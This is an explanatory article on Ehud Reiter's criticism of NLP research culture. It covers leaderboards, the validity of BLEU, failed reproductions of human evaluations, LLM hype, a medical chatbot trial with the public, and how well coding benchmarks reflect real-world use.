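# Ehud Reiter on hype, leaderboards and research quality in natural language processing

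## Ehud Reiter and his criticism of NLP research

Natural language processing (NLP) is the field that builds and studies computer systems that handle human language. Natural language generation (NLG) is the part of NLP that deals with producing text. NLG systems include chatbots and programs that turn tables of wind speeds and temperatures into written forecasts. Ehud Reiter, a computer scientist who spent most of his career at the University of Aberdeen in Scotland, is one of the best-known researchers in NLG and a persistent critic of how his colleagues work. He argues that they exaggerate what their systems can do, compete over small gains in score, run careless experiments and publish too much. He thinks the arrival of large language models (LLMs), which learn from very large amounts of text and power chatbots, has not solved any of these problems.

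### Career

Reiter received his doctorate in NLG from Harvard in 1990 and taught at the University of Aberdeen from 1995, according to his staff profile there, *Professor Ehud Reiter*. The author biography on The Portobello Bookshop's page for *Building Natural Language Generation Systems* credits him with over 200 papers and eight patents. His projects included software that wrote personal stories for children with communication difficulties and updates for parents of babies in neonatal care, according to the university's notice of his retirement, *Ehud Reiter*. He and his colleagues spun the company Data2Text out of the university in 2009, according to Arria NLG. He also co-founded Arria, whose software writes financial reports, business summaries and weather forecasts, and was its chief scientist for many years.

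Reiter has written two books on NLG, one with Robert Dale in 2000 and one alone around the end of 2024. The earlier book says little about evaluation, the subject that later made him a critic. *Survey of the State of the Art in Natural Language Generation* (2017) called it arguably still the most complete survey available, but found its lack of any discussion of evaluation methodology "striking". By the time he retired, evaluation was arguably the area of his strongest influence, according to his colleagues' *Call for Papers* for RetroEval, a symposium held in his honour in Aberdeen in June 2026.

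Reiter is now an emeritus professor and one of four editors-in-chief of *Transactions of the Association for Computational Linguistics* (TACL), a leading journal in the field. ACL, the scholarly society behind the journal, lists his term as 2026 to 2029. The editors-in-chief assign each month's submissions to a larger team of action editors and oversee the reviewing.

Most of his criticism appears on his blog. In *Reflections on blogging*, Reiter (2025) explains that he started it in late 2016 because he was worried about "LSTM mania", a rush of scientifically dubious papers about one type of neural network that was bad at the kind of NLG he cared about. Nine years later he had written 245 posts, most of them around 1,000 words long. He once turned a post into a workshop paper, but decided this was a poor use of time because the paper took about two weeks and the post had taken a few hours.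 Much of his criticism has therefore never been peer reviewed, though he often links to his own peer-reviewed papers.

### How researchers make and judge an NLP paper

Suppose a researcher has an idea for producing better summaries of news articles. She takes a dataset of articles, each with an existing reference summary, and splits it into training, validation and test data. She trains her system on the first part, adjusts it on the second, and keeps the third for the end. She then scores the system's output on the test articles with a metric, a formula that needs no human judge. The two best-known metrics, BLEU and ROUGE, measure how much the words in the output overlap with those in the reference texts. According to Reiter's *NLG Evaluation* (2026), by 2010 the field expected papers on machine translation to use BLEU and papers on summarisation to use ROUGE.

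A benchmark is a fixed set of test items with a scoring method. A leaderboard is a public record of which systems score highest on a given dataset and metric, and the best score so far is called the state of the art. A researcher's paper usually centres on a table in which her system beats that score, often by a little. Since LLMs became dominant, the table may instead compare several of them on the same task. In *Comparing performance of LLMs is not very interesting*, Reiter (2026) describes such tables as part of the standard way of writing NLP papers, and complains that the models in them are probably obsolete by the time anyone reads the results.

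Researchers can also test a system in other ways. In a human evaluation, people judge its output or try to use it. In a shared task, organisers hold back the test data until the competing teams have built their systems, then score the results themselves. Some researchers now use one LLM to grade another's output. The rarest method, a real-world impact evaluation, measures what changes for users once a system is in use.

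The finished paper goes to reviewers, other researchers who recommend accepting or rejecting it. An editor can also reject a paper without sending it to reviewers, which is called a desk rejection. Conferences matter more in NLP than in most sciences, especially those of the ACL and its regional chapters. Most submissions to these conferences go through a shared system called ACL Rolling Review (ARR). Reviewing used to be a much smaller operation. Reiter recalls that in 1990 eleven senior researchers reviewed every submission to the ACL conference.

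### The complaint as he put it in June 2026

Reiter gave the closing talk at the Aberdeen symposium and wrote it up the following week. Reiter (2026), in *I am worried by NLP research culture*, lists eight ways in which the field neglects scientific rigour:

- Researchers use poor datasets even when better ones are available.
- They use benchmarks that do not mean very much.
- They go on using obsolete measures such as ROUGE, because these are "standards" and leaderboards rely on them.
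- They show little interest in reproducibility, that is, in whether an experiment gives the same result when somebody repeats it.
- They execute experiments poorly.
- They test LLMs on items that were already in the training data. This is data contamination, and it inflates scores.
- They take minimal interest in real-world impact.
- They fixate on beating leaderboards.

The items overlap considerably. A leaderboard fixes both the dataset and the metric, so anyone who competes on it inherits the faults of both. The items also differ in the damage they do. A bug or a contaminated test set makes the reported number wrong, and repeating the experiment with clean code or fresh data can expose the error. A poor dataset or a meaningless benchmark may produce an accurate number that doesn't show whether the system is useful. Someone has to compare scores with what happens to users to find that out.

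He then turns to cheating. The clearest sign of it is the hallucinated citation, a reference to a work that does not exist, usually invented by an LLM. He says the ACL conference desk-rejected 100 submissions for such citations in 2026, and he suspects that invented data, which is much harder to detect, is also common. His last complaint is that the field is closed to new ideas and new people. He says reviewers reject work because it does not use neural networks, and that the emphasis on huge conferences excludes people who cannot easily travel. Caring responsibilities made travel difficult for him for most of his career.

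### Culture and individuals

These complaints are all about research culture, a term Reiter takes from the Royal Society, Britain's national academy of sciences, which defines it as the "behaviours, values, expectations, attitudes and norms" of research communities. A culture in this sense governs how members typically behave, but any of them can choose to behave differently. Reiter says that many NLP researchers do try to do careful science.

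Reiter's November 2025 post *Hard to Change Poor Research Culture* gives the example that best explains why he thinks in terms of culture. A senior researcher once told him that she agreed with his concerns in principle but would not change what she did, because the field accepted it. She was neither ignorant nor dishonest, but she had no reason to do extra work that reviewers did not ask for. Better training or a stronger conscience in a few individuals would not have changed that. Reiter learned to think this way partly at Arria, from Barbara Kendall, an Olympic gold medallist who advises companies on organisational culture. She told him that a culture is hard to change once people have settled into it.

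Testing Reiter's claims requires evidence about typical NLP research, such as how often experiments fail when others repeat them or what reviewers and editors let through. He grants that excellent papers exist, so citing many of them does not refute him, and a handful of terrible papers is not enough to prove him right.

He also thinks research cultures can change, given the right moment or enough pressure. Around twenty years ago, the founders of WMT, the annual shared task in machine translation, insisted on human evaluation while their field was still taking shape. He credits them with the better standards translation research has had since. In medicine, the leading journals jointly refused to publish trials whose designs researchers had not registered in advance, and registration became widespread.

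### How his view moved

In February 2020, Reiter suspected that many reported improvements in NLP came from fitting systems to particular test sets. Reiter (2020), in *Do people “cheat” by overfitting test data*, recalls asking a speech recognition researcher, twenty years earlier, why so many published improvements of 1% did not add up to rapid progress. The researcher replied that most of them came from fitting systems to one particular test set. This could easily happen in NLP too. One well-known NLG test set has 630 items, so a researcher who finds six that the system handles badly and fixes them gains about 1%. Trying many versions on the same test data and keeping the best has a similar effect, even if nobody intends to cheat. However, *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning*, an independent study of over a hundred competitions on the Kaggle platform, found little evidence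 of substantial overfitting there.

Reiter had stronger evidence that July. *Small differences in BLEU are meaningless* (Reiter, 2020) reports an analysis in which Nitika Mathur and two colleagues compared metric scores with human judgements of the same translation systems. On his reading, when one system led another by one or two BLEU points, a common margin in academic papers, there was only a 50% chance that people would prefer it. A lead of three to five points raised the chance to 75%, and he guessed from the graphs that a 95% chance would require a lead of about ten. A reader objected in the comments that small gains might still add up over the years, so a strict standard would hold back useful ideas. Reiter replied that anyone claiming a slight improvement should use an evaluation that can detect one. His argument is stronger, because if a small lead doesn't predict what people prefer,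 a long series of small leads doesn't predict much either. He was still fairly hopeful, and expected real change over the next five to ten years.

By November 2022, Reiter objected to leaderboards as a format. *I dont like leaderboards* (Reiter, 2022) argues that they produce weak science and draw people away from questions that do not fit the format, such as what users want from a system or how to maintain it as the world changes. He exempted well-run shared tasks from the first criticism. ChatGPT came out two days after the post, and in March 2023 he pointed out that a culture of claiming the top slot makes little sense when the systems, and therefore their scores, keep changing (Reiter, 2023).

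For a while, Reiter thought LLMs might improve NLP research. In *NLP has become much more interesting*, from December 2023, Reiter (2023) says that around 2018 he had struggled to find papers worth proposing to his reading group, but that he now had plenty to choose from. He saw more careful evaluation and more work on fundamentals, "perhaps" because of ChatGPT and the push towards real use. He praised, for example, a paper by Marzena Karpinska and Mohit Iyyer in which professional translators assessed literary translations by LLMs in 18 language pairs.

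Reiter's hope did not last. In September 2025 he still thought techniques had become much better, and he rated LLM graders well above BLEU, but he thought a poor culture still encouraged weak evaluations. Two months later he wrote that the field may have had a chance to improve matters around 2023 but had missed it. He added that evaluation had in some ways got worse, because OpenAI and other companies promoted metrics of little relevance to users.

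In the June 2026 post, Reiter goes further and says that research culture is worse than it was in 1990. His own history of the field complicates this. The main international NLG conference had 25 papers in 1990, and Reiter reports that none included a structured quantitative test of a hypothesis. Researchers argued for their systems on linguistic or engineering grounds, often without numbers. If rigour means testing claims by experiment, 1990 had very little of it. His comparison is about motives. He says people then cared about scientific findings, while many now care about getting enough papers into ACL conferences to start or finish a doctorate or win promotion. That could well be true, and would fit his view that NLP has improved hugely in most other respects. But his evidence for what researchers wanted in 1990 is his memory of a much smaller community, which by his own account already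 had its fashions.

### What he relies on, and where he stands

His strongest evidence comes from his own studies. For *A Structured Review of the Validity of BLEU* (2018), he gathered 284 correlations between BLEU and human judgements from 34 papers, and concluded that the metric is suitable for diagnosing problems in translation systems but not for testing scientific hypotheses. Such a review can settle what a metric is good for, at least for the systems built by then. Since 2021 he has also worked with Anya Belz on repeating earlier human evaluations, and he lists problems the team found, including bugs in code, wrongly excluded data and errors in reporting. Reproduction studies show that serious faults get past reviewers. It is harder to tell how common such faults are across the field, because the findings depend on which experiments the team chose and which authors cooperated.

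Reiter also relies on trials by other people, such as a randomised study by Andrew Bean and colleagues in which LLMs handled health queries well when given the scenario directly, but much worse when members of the public asked the questions. Such a trial is good evidence that a test score can be misleading about a particular use, but it doesn't show why researchers prefer test scores.

Reiter's editorial work lets him see papers that are never published, which an audit of the published literature cannot cover. Reiter (2026), in *Desk rejection is an unfortunate necessity*, says that in some months TACL desk-rejects two thirds of its submissions, but the most common reason is a breach of the formatting rules, so the figure is a poor guide to the quality of the science. The rest of his evidence is anecdotal: the speech researcher, the senior colleague who would not change, and doctoral students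 who told him they had dropped promising ideas because these were too hard to publish. Such stories show how a bad incentive affects a person, but not how many people it affects.

Reiter is not a neutral observer either. He thinks the NLG community has a much better research culture than the wider ACL community, and he chaired its special interest group from 2019 to 2022. He built his reputation, and helped build a company, on systems that follow hand-written rules, the kind of work he says reviewers now dismiss. He wrote in 2020 that he enjoyed reviewing for TACL and found most other reviewing a chore, and he now helps to run the journal. He has also spent years trying to improve human evaluation, which he calls the best way to judge the subtler qualities of LLMs in the abstract of his CiTIUS talk, *High quality human evaluation of generated texts*.

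None of this makes him wrong, and he also criticizes his own side. The experiments in which his team found so many faults were human evaluations, and in November 2025 he wrote that he saw limited interest at TACL in insisting on better experiments. Independent evidence matters most for his comparisons between communities, since he has spent his career in the one he prefers.

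## Leaderboards and weak experiments: literature audits and repeated studies

### The argument of November 2022

Reiter wrote *I dont like leaderboards* after the ACL announced a "reality check" track for its 2023 conference. The track invited papers on whether reported benchmark improvements mean anything. Reiter considered submitting one and set out his complaints in the post. He had seen "zillions" of papers reporting small gains on leaderboard tasks and found very few worth reading.

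Reiter starts with poor science. Many experiments suffer from buggy code or sloppy technique. Researchers also get to know the test data of a popular leaderboard, which can steer them towards methods that suit that data even if they never train on it. Finally, researchers can easily run hundreds or thousands of variants, and a few will do well by luck.

Luck alone can make a system look better than its rival, as an example with invented numbers shows. A researcher's new system is exactly as good as its rival, and she compares the two with a statistical test that wrongly reports an improvement 5% of the time. If she makes 20 independent runs, her chance of at least one false win is 1 − 0.95^20, or about 64%. If scores also vary between runs with a standard deviation of 0.5 points, the best of the 20 will on average be about 0.9 points above the system's true level, which is about the size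 of the gains many papers report.

*Single training runs and estimates of variance* (2020), a blog post about machine translation, treats any BLEU score as one draw from the range of scores a system would get with different random seeds, the numbers that fix the random choices made in training. In its example, a larger model scored higher than the baseline, but the gap was small enough to be due to chance. The author then cites one of their own papers, which, like many others, reported scores from single runs.

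Reiter exempts well-run shared tasks from this part of his criticism, because hidden test data and independent scoring prevent familiarity with the test data and reduce most of the effect of luck. The Kaggle study that found little overfitting is more consistent with this exemption than it is evidence against Reiter, since Kaggle competitors do not have the test answers, while a researcher working alone on a public dataset usually has them.

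Reiter's second complaint is about data. He says the two most common datasets for news summarisation, CNN/DailyMail and XSum, do not contain real news summaries. Many leaderboard papers used WeatherGov, a set of weather forecasts generated by a program with hand-written rules, so researchers were training neural networks to imitate a simpler program that already existed. Reiter could not see why anyone would want to do this. He adds that most leaderboards leave out data cleaning, which often matters more than the choice of model in real applications.

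Reiter argues that leaderboards rely on metrics that are poor measures of usefulness. Most leaderboards in neural NLG do not measure accuracy properly, probably because doing so takes a lot of work. Leaderboards also rank systems by average performance, but users may care more about the worst case, especially where safety is at stake, and two systems with the same average can have very different worst outputs.

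Reiter's last complaint is that leaderboards leave out research on user needs, maintenance, and how to test software whose output may vary from run to run. In the comments, a first-year doctoral student asked how to handle this randomness, since earlier papers on the student's task had avoided it with a method that always picks the most likely next word. Reiter replied that he had meant testing as software engineers use the term, and that companies had only ad hoc solutions for it.

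The exemption does not cover these later complaints, because a shared task can also have poor data or a poor metric. Hiding the test data also does not stop people from caring mainly about who won. TREC, a long-running series of evaluations of search technology, asks participants to sign a form that forbids them to advertise their results. The call for papers for MRQA, a 2019 shared task on answering questions about texts, stressed aims such as understanding errors and coping with new kinds of text, but the task's web page opened with a leaderboard and congratulations to the winners.

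Reiter suspects that leaderboards lead researchers to neglect the study of what users want, but he gives little evidence for this. That work requires access to users, which many academics lack, so it might be unpopular even without leaderboards.

### What BLEU scores predicted

The evidence on metrics is much better, at least for systems of the 2000s and 2010s. For his 2018 review, Reiter borrowed an approach from medicine, where researchers often measure something convenient, such as the amount of virus in a patient's blood, instead of whether the patient lives longer. The German institute that assesses treatments accepts such a substitute only if reliable studies show a correlation of roughly 0.7 or more with the real outcome. Reiter applied this standard to his 284 correlations. Most passed where researchers used BLEU to compare whole translation systems, but the correlations were poor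 for individual texts and for NLG.

Even the good result varied widely from year to year. The WMT organisers reported that the correlation between BLEU and human rankings of systems translating news from German into English was 0.12 in 2008 and 0.90 in 2013. For English into German, it was −0.43 in 2009 and 0.83 in 2013. Reiter concluded that it was hard to predict whether BLEU would work in a new setting. Only one of the 34 papers compared the BLEU scores of whole systems with how well people performed a task, and all its correlations were low or negative. None measured the effect on real users. The review covered only BLEU, so it does not show whether his similar complaint about ROUGE is right.

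*Tangled up in BLEU* (Mathur, Baldwin and Cohn, 2020), the study behind Reiter's July 2020 post, suggests one reason for these swings. A correlation over ten or fifteen systems is unstable, and a single terrible system can inflate it, because almost any metric can separate terrible translations from decent ones. Removing two outlying systems from the 2019 results for English into Kazakh lowered BLEU's correlation with human judgement from 0.85 to 0.58.

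They then compared 1,362 pairs of systems, which is closer to how researchers use the metric. When one system had a statistically significant BLEU lead of less than three points, human judges found no significant difference in more than half of the pairs. With a lead of three to five points, about a quarter of the pairs were still of similar quality. When BLEU showed no significant difference, the judges found one system better in half of the pairs.

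A lead of one or two points was weak evidence of a better system, but not worthless. Reiter's 50% figure makes it sound like a coin toss, but in most of the remaining cases the judges saw no clear difference. This gives some support to the reader who told Reiter that small gains might add up over the years. The same reader wanted reviewers to give more weight to the strength of an idea, and agreed that they should probably reject an over-engineered system that offers only a minor BLEU gain. Mathur and colleagues are closer to Reiter, advising researchers to replace BLEU with better metrics and never to base an important conclusion on a small change in score alone.

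Few researchers had been switching from BLEU to newer metrics. Slator, a news site for the translation industry, reported on a survey that counted at least 108 new metrics between 2010 and 2020. Of these, 89% had never appeared in any paper in the ACL's archive other than the ones that proposed them. The survey assumed that researchers kept using BLEU partly so that they could compare their scores with earlier work.

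### Repeating earlier human evaluations

Reiter's charge of careless experiments rests mainly on ReproHum, a project led by Anya Belz in which Reiter, Craig Thomson and many partner laboratories repeat earlier human evaluations. The original plan was for several laboratories to repeat the same experiments and find out what makes a result reproducible. Belz, Thomson and colleagues (2023), in *Missing Information, Unresponsive Authors, Experimental Flaws*, explain why they had to abandon it. They lost most of their candidates before they could repeat anything:

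| Stage | Papers left |
|---|---|
| Search for human evaluations in ACL conference papers and TACL, 2018–2022 | 177 |
| After removing unsuitable papers and those too expensive to repeat | 116 |
| Author replied to an email | 45 |
| Author supplied enough information to continue | 20 |
| All the necessary details were clear for at least one experiment | 15 |

The final 15 papers are 13% of the 116 suitable ones. Fewer than 5% of the 116 gave enough public information for someone else to repeat the experiment. About half did not report how many people had taken part. When authors replied but could not help, the most common reason was that they had left their position, usually as a graduate student, and nobody had kept the files.

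The team then chose six experiments to repeat and, while preparing, found flaws in five of them. In some cases the flaws made the original conclusions unreliable. The team switched to a design in which it first standardises and corrects an experiment, then has two laboratories run it and compares the two new results.

In *Common Flaws in NLP Evaluation Experiments*, Reiter (2024) summarises a journal article he wrote with Thomson and Belz, and says that they found flaws in every paper they tried to replicate. Bugs showed evaluators the wrong texts or added up the results incorrectly, and badly designed interfaces led people to enter the wrong data. Some researchers dropped participants ad hoc, printed the wrong numbers or revealed the identities of crowdworkers. The remedies are mundane, such as trying out the interface before the experiment and generating tables directly from the data instead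 of typing them in.

Reviewers would have struggled to catch most of this, because they seldom have the code or raw data and have little time to study them if they do. Reiter cites a 2020 study by Carlisle of papers submitted to a medical journal. Carlisle judged 1% of them worthless from reading the papers alone, but 26% when detailed data were available. Reiter suspects NLP would do at least as badly, but his team examined too few experiments to estimate a rate.

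A flawed experiment can still reach the right answer, so it matters what happens when somebody runs it again. Belz, Thomson and colleagues (2025), in *The 2025 ReproNLP Shared Task on Reproducibility of Evaluations in NLP*, report eight new attempts covering six original experiments, with very mixed results:

- A laboratory at Tianjin University repeated a comparison of summaries written in a different language from the source text. Its scores were almost identical to the originals, and the ranking was the same.
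- At the University of Twente, evaluators gave lower readability scores than the original ones to questions and answers about children's stories, but they ranked the systems in the same order.
- At the University of Bucharest, evaluators checked computer-written definitions of scientific terms for errors. In the original experiment, both evaluators had found errors in 16% of one system's definitions. In the repeat the figure was 57%, and most of the ranking changed.
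- At Charles University, people judged how well rewritten sentences kept their meaning. The system that had originally come first, with 90 points out of 100, came last with 46.
- Two laboratories repeated a comparison of two summarisation systems and disagreed about which was better.

A result can fail to reproduce even when nobody was careless. Thomson, Reiter and colleagues (2025), in *Evolving Stances on Reproducibility*, note that otherwise identical experiments can give different results because they happen to use different evaluators or test items. The definitions experiment used only two evaluators, so luck could easily have played a part. Dinkar, Abercrombie and Rieser, in *ReproHum #0927-03*, could not reproduce an earlier result about the fluency of generated text, but they had limited information about the original study and no access to its pool of participants. When laboratories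 disagree, the ReproNLP organisers now also ask LLMs to judge the outputs and see which side they support, but warn that the other side may simply have recruited an unusual group of people.

The missing information is probably typical of human evaluations at leading venues, since the team examined 116 papers and could see what was missing without anyone's cooperation. It is harder to generalise from the flaws, because the team picked its six experiments for a balance of features, from among authors who had kept their files and were willing to share them. Such authors may well be more careful than average, but the team also excluded expensive studies and those that needed specialists such as doctors, which may be among the best. Even if the six were a random sample, finding flaws in five of them would be consistent with a true rate anywhere from about 36% to over 99%. This is enough evidence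 to say that serious flaws are not rare, but not that nearly all human evaluations have them.

ReproHum also did not study experiments that use only metrics, though Reiter suspects they are just as bad. *NLP Reproducibility For All* (2023) gives him some support. It considered 24 papers from 2018 to 2022 for students to try to reproduce, and reproduced the results of only three within its set limits. The aim was to find teaching material, not to measure the field, but 21 failures out of 24 is a poor result for experiments that mostly need a computer.

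Researchers judge metrics by comparing them with human evaluations, so if human evaluations are unreliable, so is part of the evidence against BLEU, which is awkward for Reiter. Belz and colleagues make the general point themselves. The WMT data behind *Tangled up in BLEU* are more reliable than most, with around 1,500 to 2,500 ratings per system for many language pairs and hidden checks to filter out careless raters. The 34 papers in Reiter's review are more mixed, which may be another reason their correlations vary so much.

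### Audits and checklists

Repeating experiments is slow, so researchers can repeat only a few and must treat them as representative of thousands. An audit covers many more papers in less depth. In *Awes, Laws, and Flaws From Today's LLM Research*, De Wynter (2024) used OpenAI's GPT-4o to check over 2,000 works on LLMs from 2020 to 2024 for signs of good practice. Of these, 57% claimed state-of-the-art results, and only a quarter of those supported the claim with statistical tests. Papers that made no such claim used tests more often. Among papers claiming state-of-the-art results, the share with statistical tests fell between 2023 and 2024, as did the share that released code or data.

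The first of these findings, that the papers that most need to rule out luck are the least likely to try, is close to what Reiter would predict. The true figure may be even worse, because the instructions to GPT-4o gave Pearson correlation as an example of a significance test, which it is not by itself. The fall in sharing of code and data is less certain. When de Wynter checked samples by hand, the model was right about statistical tests 89% of the time but about the release of code and data only 74% of the time. The audit also favoured highly cited papers, included work from other fields, and recorded only whether a feature was present, so a badly chosen test counted the same as a good one.

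De Wynter is more hopeful about checklists, the questions about methods that many conferences make authors answer. *A Systematic Review of Reproducibility Research in Natural Language Processing* (2021), which Reiter wrote with Belz and others, said checklists seemed likely to make reproducibility a standard part of reviewing. Four years later, Belz and colleagues wrote that, despite the checklists, authors still did not share enough for others to repeat their work. In de Wynter's audit, however, papers with a section on limitations became 40% more common between 2021 and 2022, around the time ACL conferences began to require one. The share then held steady while several other good practices declined. De Wynter did not separate the papers by venue, so the audit does not prove that the requirement caused the increase, but the timing makes it likely.

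Both findings can be right. Anyone can see whether a paper has the compulsory limitations section, and an author can write one in an hour. Keeping the interface, the raw data and the exact instructions takes effort throughout a project, and nobody finds out that they are missing until somebody asks for them. *What Limits Us?* (2026), a study of the limitations that NLP authors report, puts 181 papers (1.13%) in a category for missing documentation, incomplete code and omitted settings, and 5.96% in another for unfair comparisons, inconsistent set-ups and worn-out benchmarks. ReproHum could repeat so few human evaluations that authors seem to be leaving out a very common limitation. Checklists can change what authors write, but there is little sign so far that they have made experiments easier to repeat.

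### Repairing leaderboards

Some researchers who see these faults still want to keep leaderboards. Rodriguez, Barrow and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluation Examples Are Not Equally Informative*, say that leaderboards push the field forward, and propose to repair them with a method from educational testing. An ordinary leaderboard gives every test item the same weight. Rodriguez and colleagues use a statistical model that estimates the difficulty of each item and the skill of each system together, from the systems' right and wrong answers. An item that every system gets right doesn't help separate good systems from bad ones, and one that strong systems fail but weak ones pass may have a wrong answer in the key.

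Researchers can also use the model to judge how far to trust a ranking and to help detect overfitting. This would answer much of Reiter's complaint about poor science and, since the model finds mistakes in a dataset, some of his complaint about data. It would not fix WeatherGov, whose texts are consistent but are not real forecasts, and so are the wrong thing to imitate. Nor would it show what users want. A repaired leaderboard would be a more reliable guide to which system is ahead, but Reiter's broader objection is that this is often the wrong question.

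The ACL's reviewing system already officially rejects part of the leaderboard mentality. *Using the REVAS review assistant tool in the ARR-May cycle* (ACL Rolling Review, 2026) describes software that warns reviewers when they criticise a paper for poor reasons. One such reason is that the results "do not surpass the latest SOTA". Another is treating a limitation as a weakness, which would punish authors for being honest in the required limitations section. Reviewers can choose whether to use the tool or follow its advice, and it plays no part in acceptance decisions.

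## Exaggerated claims about LLMs: forecasts, case histories and trials with users

### What Reiter calls hype

Much of what Reiter calls hype is the inference that a system is useful because it scored well on a test, for example that an LLM can do a doctor's job because it passed a medical exam. He also objects when people argue about whether a chatbot beats a professional without asking what it would be useful for.

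Reiter often cites Watson, the IBM system that beat top human players of the television quiz *Jeopardy!* in 2011, as a warning. In *LLM hype brings memories of IBM Watson*, Reiter (2023) recalls the sales campaign that followed. Arria had links with IBM, so he visited the Watson team and sat through several commercial presentations. The presentations included slick videos urging companies to join the AI revolution or get crushed, but few success stories. Almost all mentioned a project to help doctors treat cancer, which failed. At a demonstration for oil and gas executives, one man said he was impressed but could not see how Watson would help him run his oil platforms, and nobody from IBM answered him.

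The marketing of LLMs in 2023 reminded Reiter of Watson, though he thought LLMs were much more powerful. He again saw impressive demonstrations and few products with a real impact on large numbers of people. The resemblance is a good reason to ask for better evidence, but it is a poor basis for a forecast, because one product's failure is only weak evidence about the next. Reiter seems to agree, because a year later, in *We can learn from the past in AI/Medicine* (Reiter, 2024), he complained that enthusiasts knew too little about earlier booms and busts, but he still hoped and expected that things would go differently this time.

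He explains the difference between hype and promise most clearly in *chatGPT in Health* (Reiter, 2023). He called the idea that ChatGPT was better than doctors "crazy", partly because many exam questions are on the internet and so probably in its training data. He also noted that simple statistical models had beaten the average doctor at some diagnoses as early as 1954, and that diagnosis is only part of a doctor's job. Doctors had told him that the hardest part of diagnosis is getting the information they need from patients, especially those who are confused, elderly or very ill.

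In the same post he was enthusiastic about a more modest use, explaining medical data to patients. Around 2010 his student Saad Mahamood had built the Aberdeen software for parents of babies in neonatal care, and a hospital had used it for a few years. Reiter thought ChatGPT could do this better, because parents could ask it questions and it could summarise doctors' written notes. He worried about false statements, leaks of confidential data and insensitivity to anxious relatives, but thought patients would benefit if developers could solve these problems.

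### His own forecasts

Reiter's predictions about LLMs have a mixed record. In August 2020, when many people were asking him about OpenAI's new model, GPT-3, he wrote *Is GPT3 Useful for NLG?* (Reiter, 2020), warning that he had never used the model and was speculating. According to his summary on his blog's index page, he suspected that its impact on NLG would be "limited (outside of a few niches)".

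His main reason was that GPT-3 made things up, and he thought nobody would use a system that explains data to people unless it could guarantee 99.99% accuracy. He thought GPT-3 might be useful for advertising, where readers do not expect accuracy, or for suggesting wordings to developers who write rules and templates. He saw little point in using it for fiction, since tens of millions of people already write fiction for free.

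GPT-3's successors did transform NLG. ChatGPT came out just over two years later, and within a month Reiter had revised his view. In *chatGPT* (Reiter, 2022), he lists four old complaints about neural NLG: it was inaccurate, needed too much training data, could not write complex texts, and broke down when adapted to a new use. He saw major progress on all of them except accuracy. By 2026, Reiter was writing that LLMs usually produce better texts than earlier technologies, including rule-based ones, and sometimes better texts than humans do.

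Reiter correctly identified hallucination as GPT-3's main flaw but overestimated how much it would matter. He still lists it among the things evaluators need to check, but people have found plenty of uses for systems that fall well short of his standard of 99.99% accuracy. That standard came from applications in which a wrong number could do real harm, and errors matter less in most uses of text.

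In the ChatGPT post, Reiter also wrote that he did not expect a huge commercial impact within the next few years, though he thought coding assistants were especially promising. He underestimated how soon they would matter. Two years later he wrote that LLMs were having a real impact on programmers' productivity, and that even a 20% gain would be worth hundreds of billions to the world economy.

### A trial of medical chatbots

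His remark about getting information from patients has held up much better. *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, a trial by Andrew Bean and colleagues, tested something close to it. They registered the trial in advance and published it in *Nature Medicine* in February 2026. According to Adlam, in *LLM chatbots look smart in tests*, they recruited 1,298 adults in the UK and used ten scenarios written by physicians. Participants imagined that they had the symptoms described, then tried to work out what might be wrong and what to do about it. Some could consult one of three LLMs (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+), while a control group used whatever sources they normally would, such as a search engine.

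According to the trial's abstract, the models identified a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases when the researchers gave them the scenarios directly, but participants who consulted the same models did so in fewer than 34.5%, which was no better than the control group. Reiter gives higher figures for the participants, which also show no benefit from having a chatbot: 42–54% with GPT-4o, 39–50% with Llama 3, 34–40% with Command R+ and 55–67% in the control group. He may have taken them from a different measure or a subset of the cases.

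Reiter concludes that the models had enough medical knowledge and that communication was the problem. This is a fair reading of the results on naming conditions, but less so of the results on what to do next. Even when given the full scenario, the models chose the right course of action, such as calling an ambulance or waiting to see a GP, in only 56.3% of cases on average. Participants using the models chose correctly in fewer than 44.2% of cases. Better conversation would have closed the gap between those figures without making the advice reliable.

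In the trial, neither benchmark scores nor simulations in which an LLM played the patient predicted how badly real people would do, as EMJ's *Why do AI Medical Assistants Fail in the Real World?* notes. However, the participants were acting out written scenarios. People with real symptoms know more about how they feel than a scenario can tell them, and they may be more frightened or more persistent. Reiter thinks such studies should ideally involve real patients, and cites a 2026 feasibility study of a diagnostic chatbot in a primary care clinic as a step in that direction.

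### Which results outlast the models

By the time Reiter wrote about the trial in March 2026, all three models had newer versions. He used it to explain why he finds most comparisons of LLMs dull, and sorted its results by how interesting they were:

- **Not interesting:** People did better with GPT-4o than with Command R+. This does not tell anyone whether GPT-5.4 is better than Command A, the latest models in those families at the time.
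- **Interesting:** None of the models did very well. The best score that any model reaches shows how close a problem is to being solved.
- **Very interesting:** All three models did much better with the scenario in front of them than with a person describing it. A failure that several models share may point to a limitation of the technology in general.

He applies the same reasoning to prompts. If one prompt works slightly better than another with GPT-4o, a researcher cannot assume that it will also work better with the next model.

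The argument is convincing for conference papers, which often appear many months after the experiments. It is weaker when someone has to choose a model today and can get fresh results. Old scores are also useful in a series, because a rise from 3% to 40% in a year shows the pace of progress much better than a single score of 40%.

Three models released around the same time may also share a failure because they were trained in similar ways, and the next generation may not have it. Reiter allows for this when he says that a failure "may" indicate a fundamental limitation. He accepts that newer models might do better in the medical trial, but wants solid experimental data before he believes that they do.

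### Passing tests and helping programmers

After Reiter complained that LLM benchmarks do not measure real-world usefulness, some readers suggested that coding benchmarks were an exception. He answered in *Do LLM coding benchmarks measure real-world utility?* (Reiter, 2025) by comparing what he considered the best coding benchmark with a study of working engineers.

The benchmark, SWE-bench, gives an LLM real bug reports and feature requests from large open-source projects. A solution counts as correct if it passes the project's tests. Reiter thinks SWE-bench is far more realistic than the small programming puzzles in most coding benchmarks, but passing the tests does not show whether the code is clear, secure, fast or easy to maintain, or how well the LLM works with a human programmer.

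In the study, Pandey and colleagues followed 26 engineers who used GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant, on real projects. The engineers saved about a third of their time on the tasks where they used it. Savings were highest for documentation and lowest for debugging and restructuring existing code, and much higher for repetitive work than for complex work. Reiter suspects that the overall saving is inflated because people often work differently when they know someone is studying them. The study also left out requirements, design and running tests, which take up a large part of a developer's time.

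Reiter knew of no data on whether a model that did well on SWE-bench would also do well in a study like this. Related evidence came in March 2026 from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, which had asked maintainers of open-source projects to review AI solutions that passed the benchmark's tests. The maintainers would have rejected roughly half, according to The Decoder's *Half of AI-written code that passes industry test would get rejected*. This strongly supports Reiter's point about what the tests miss. But METR's *Many SWE-bench passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026) warns against treating the result as a fundamental limit, because the AI systems could not revise their code after feedback, as a human developer would.

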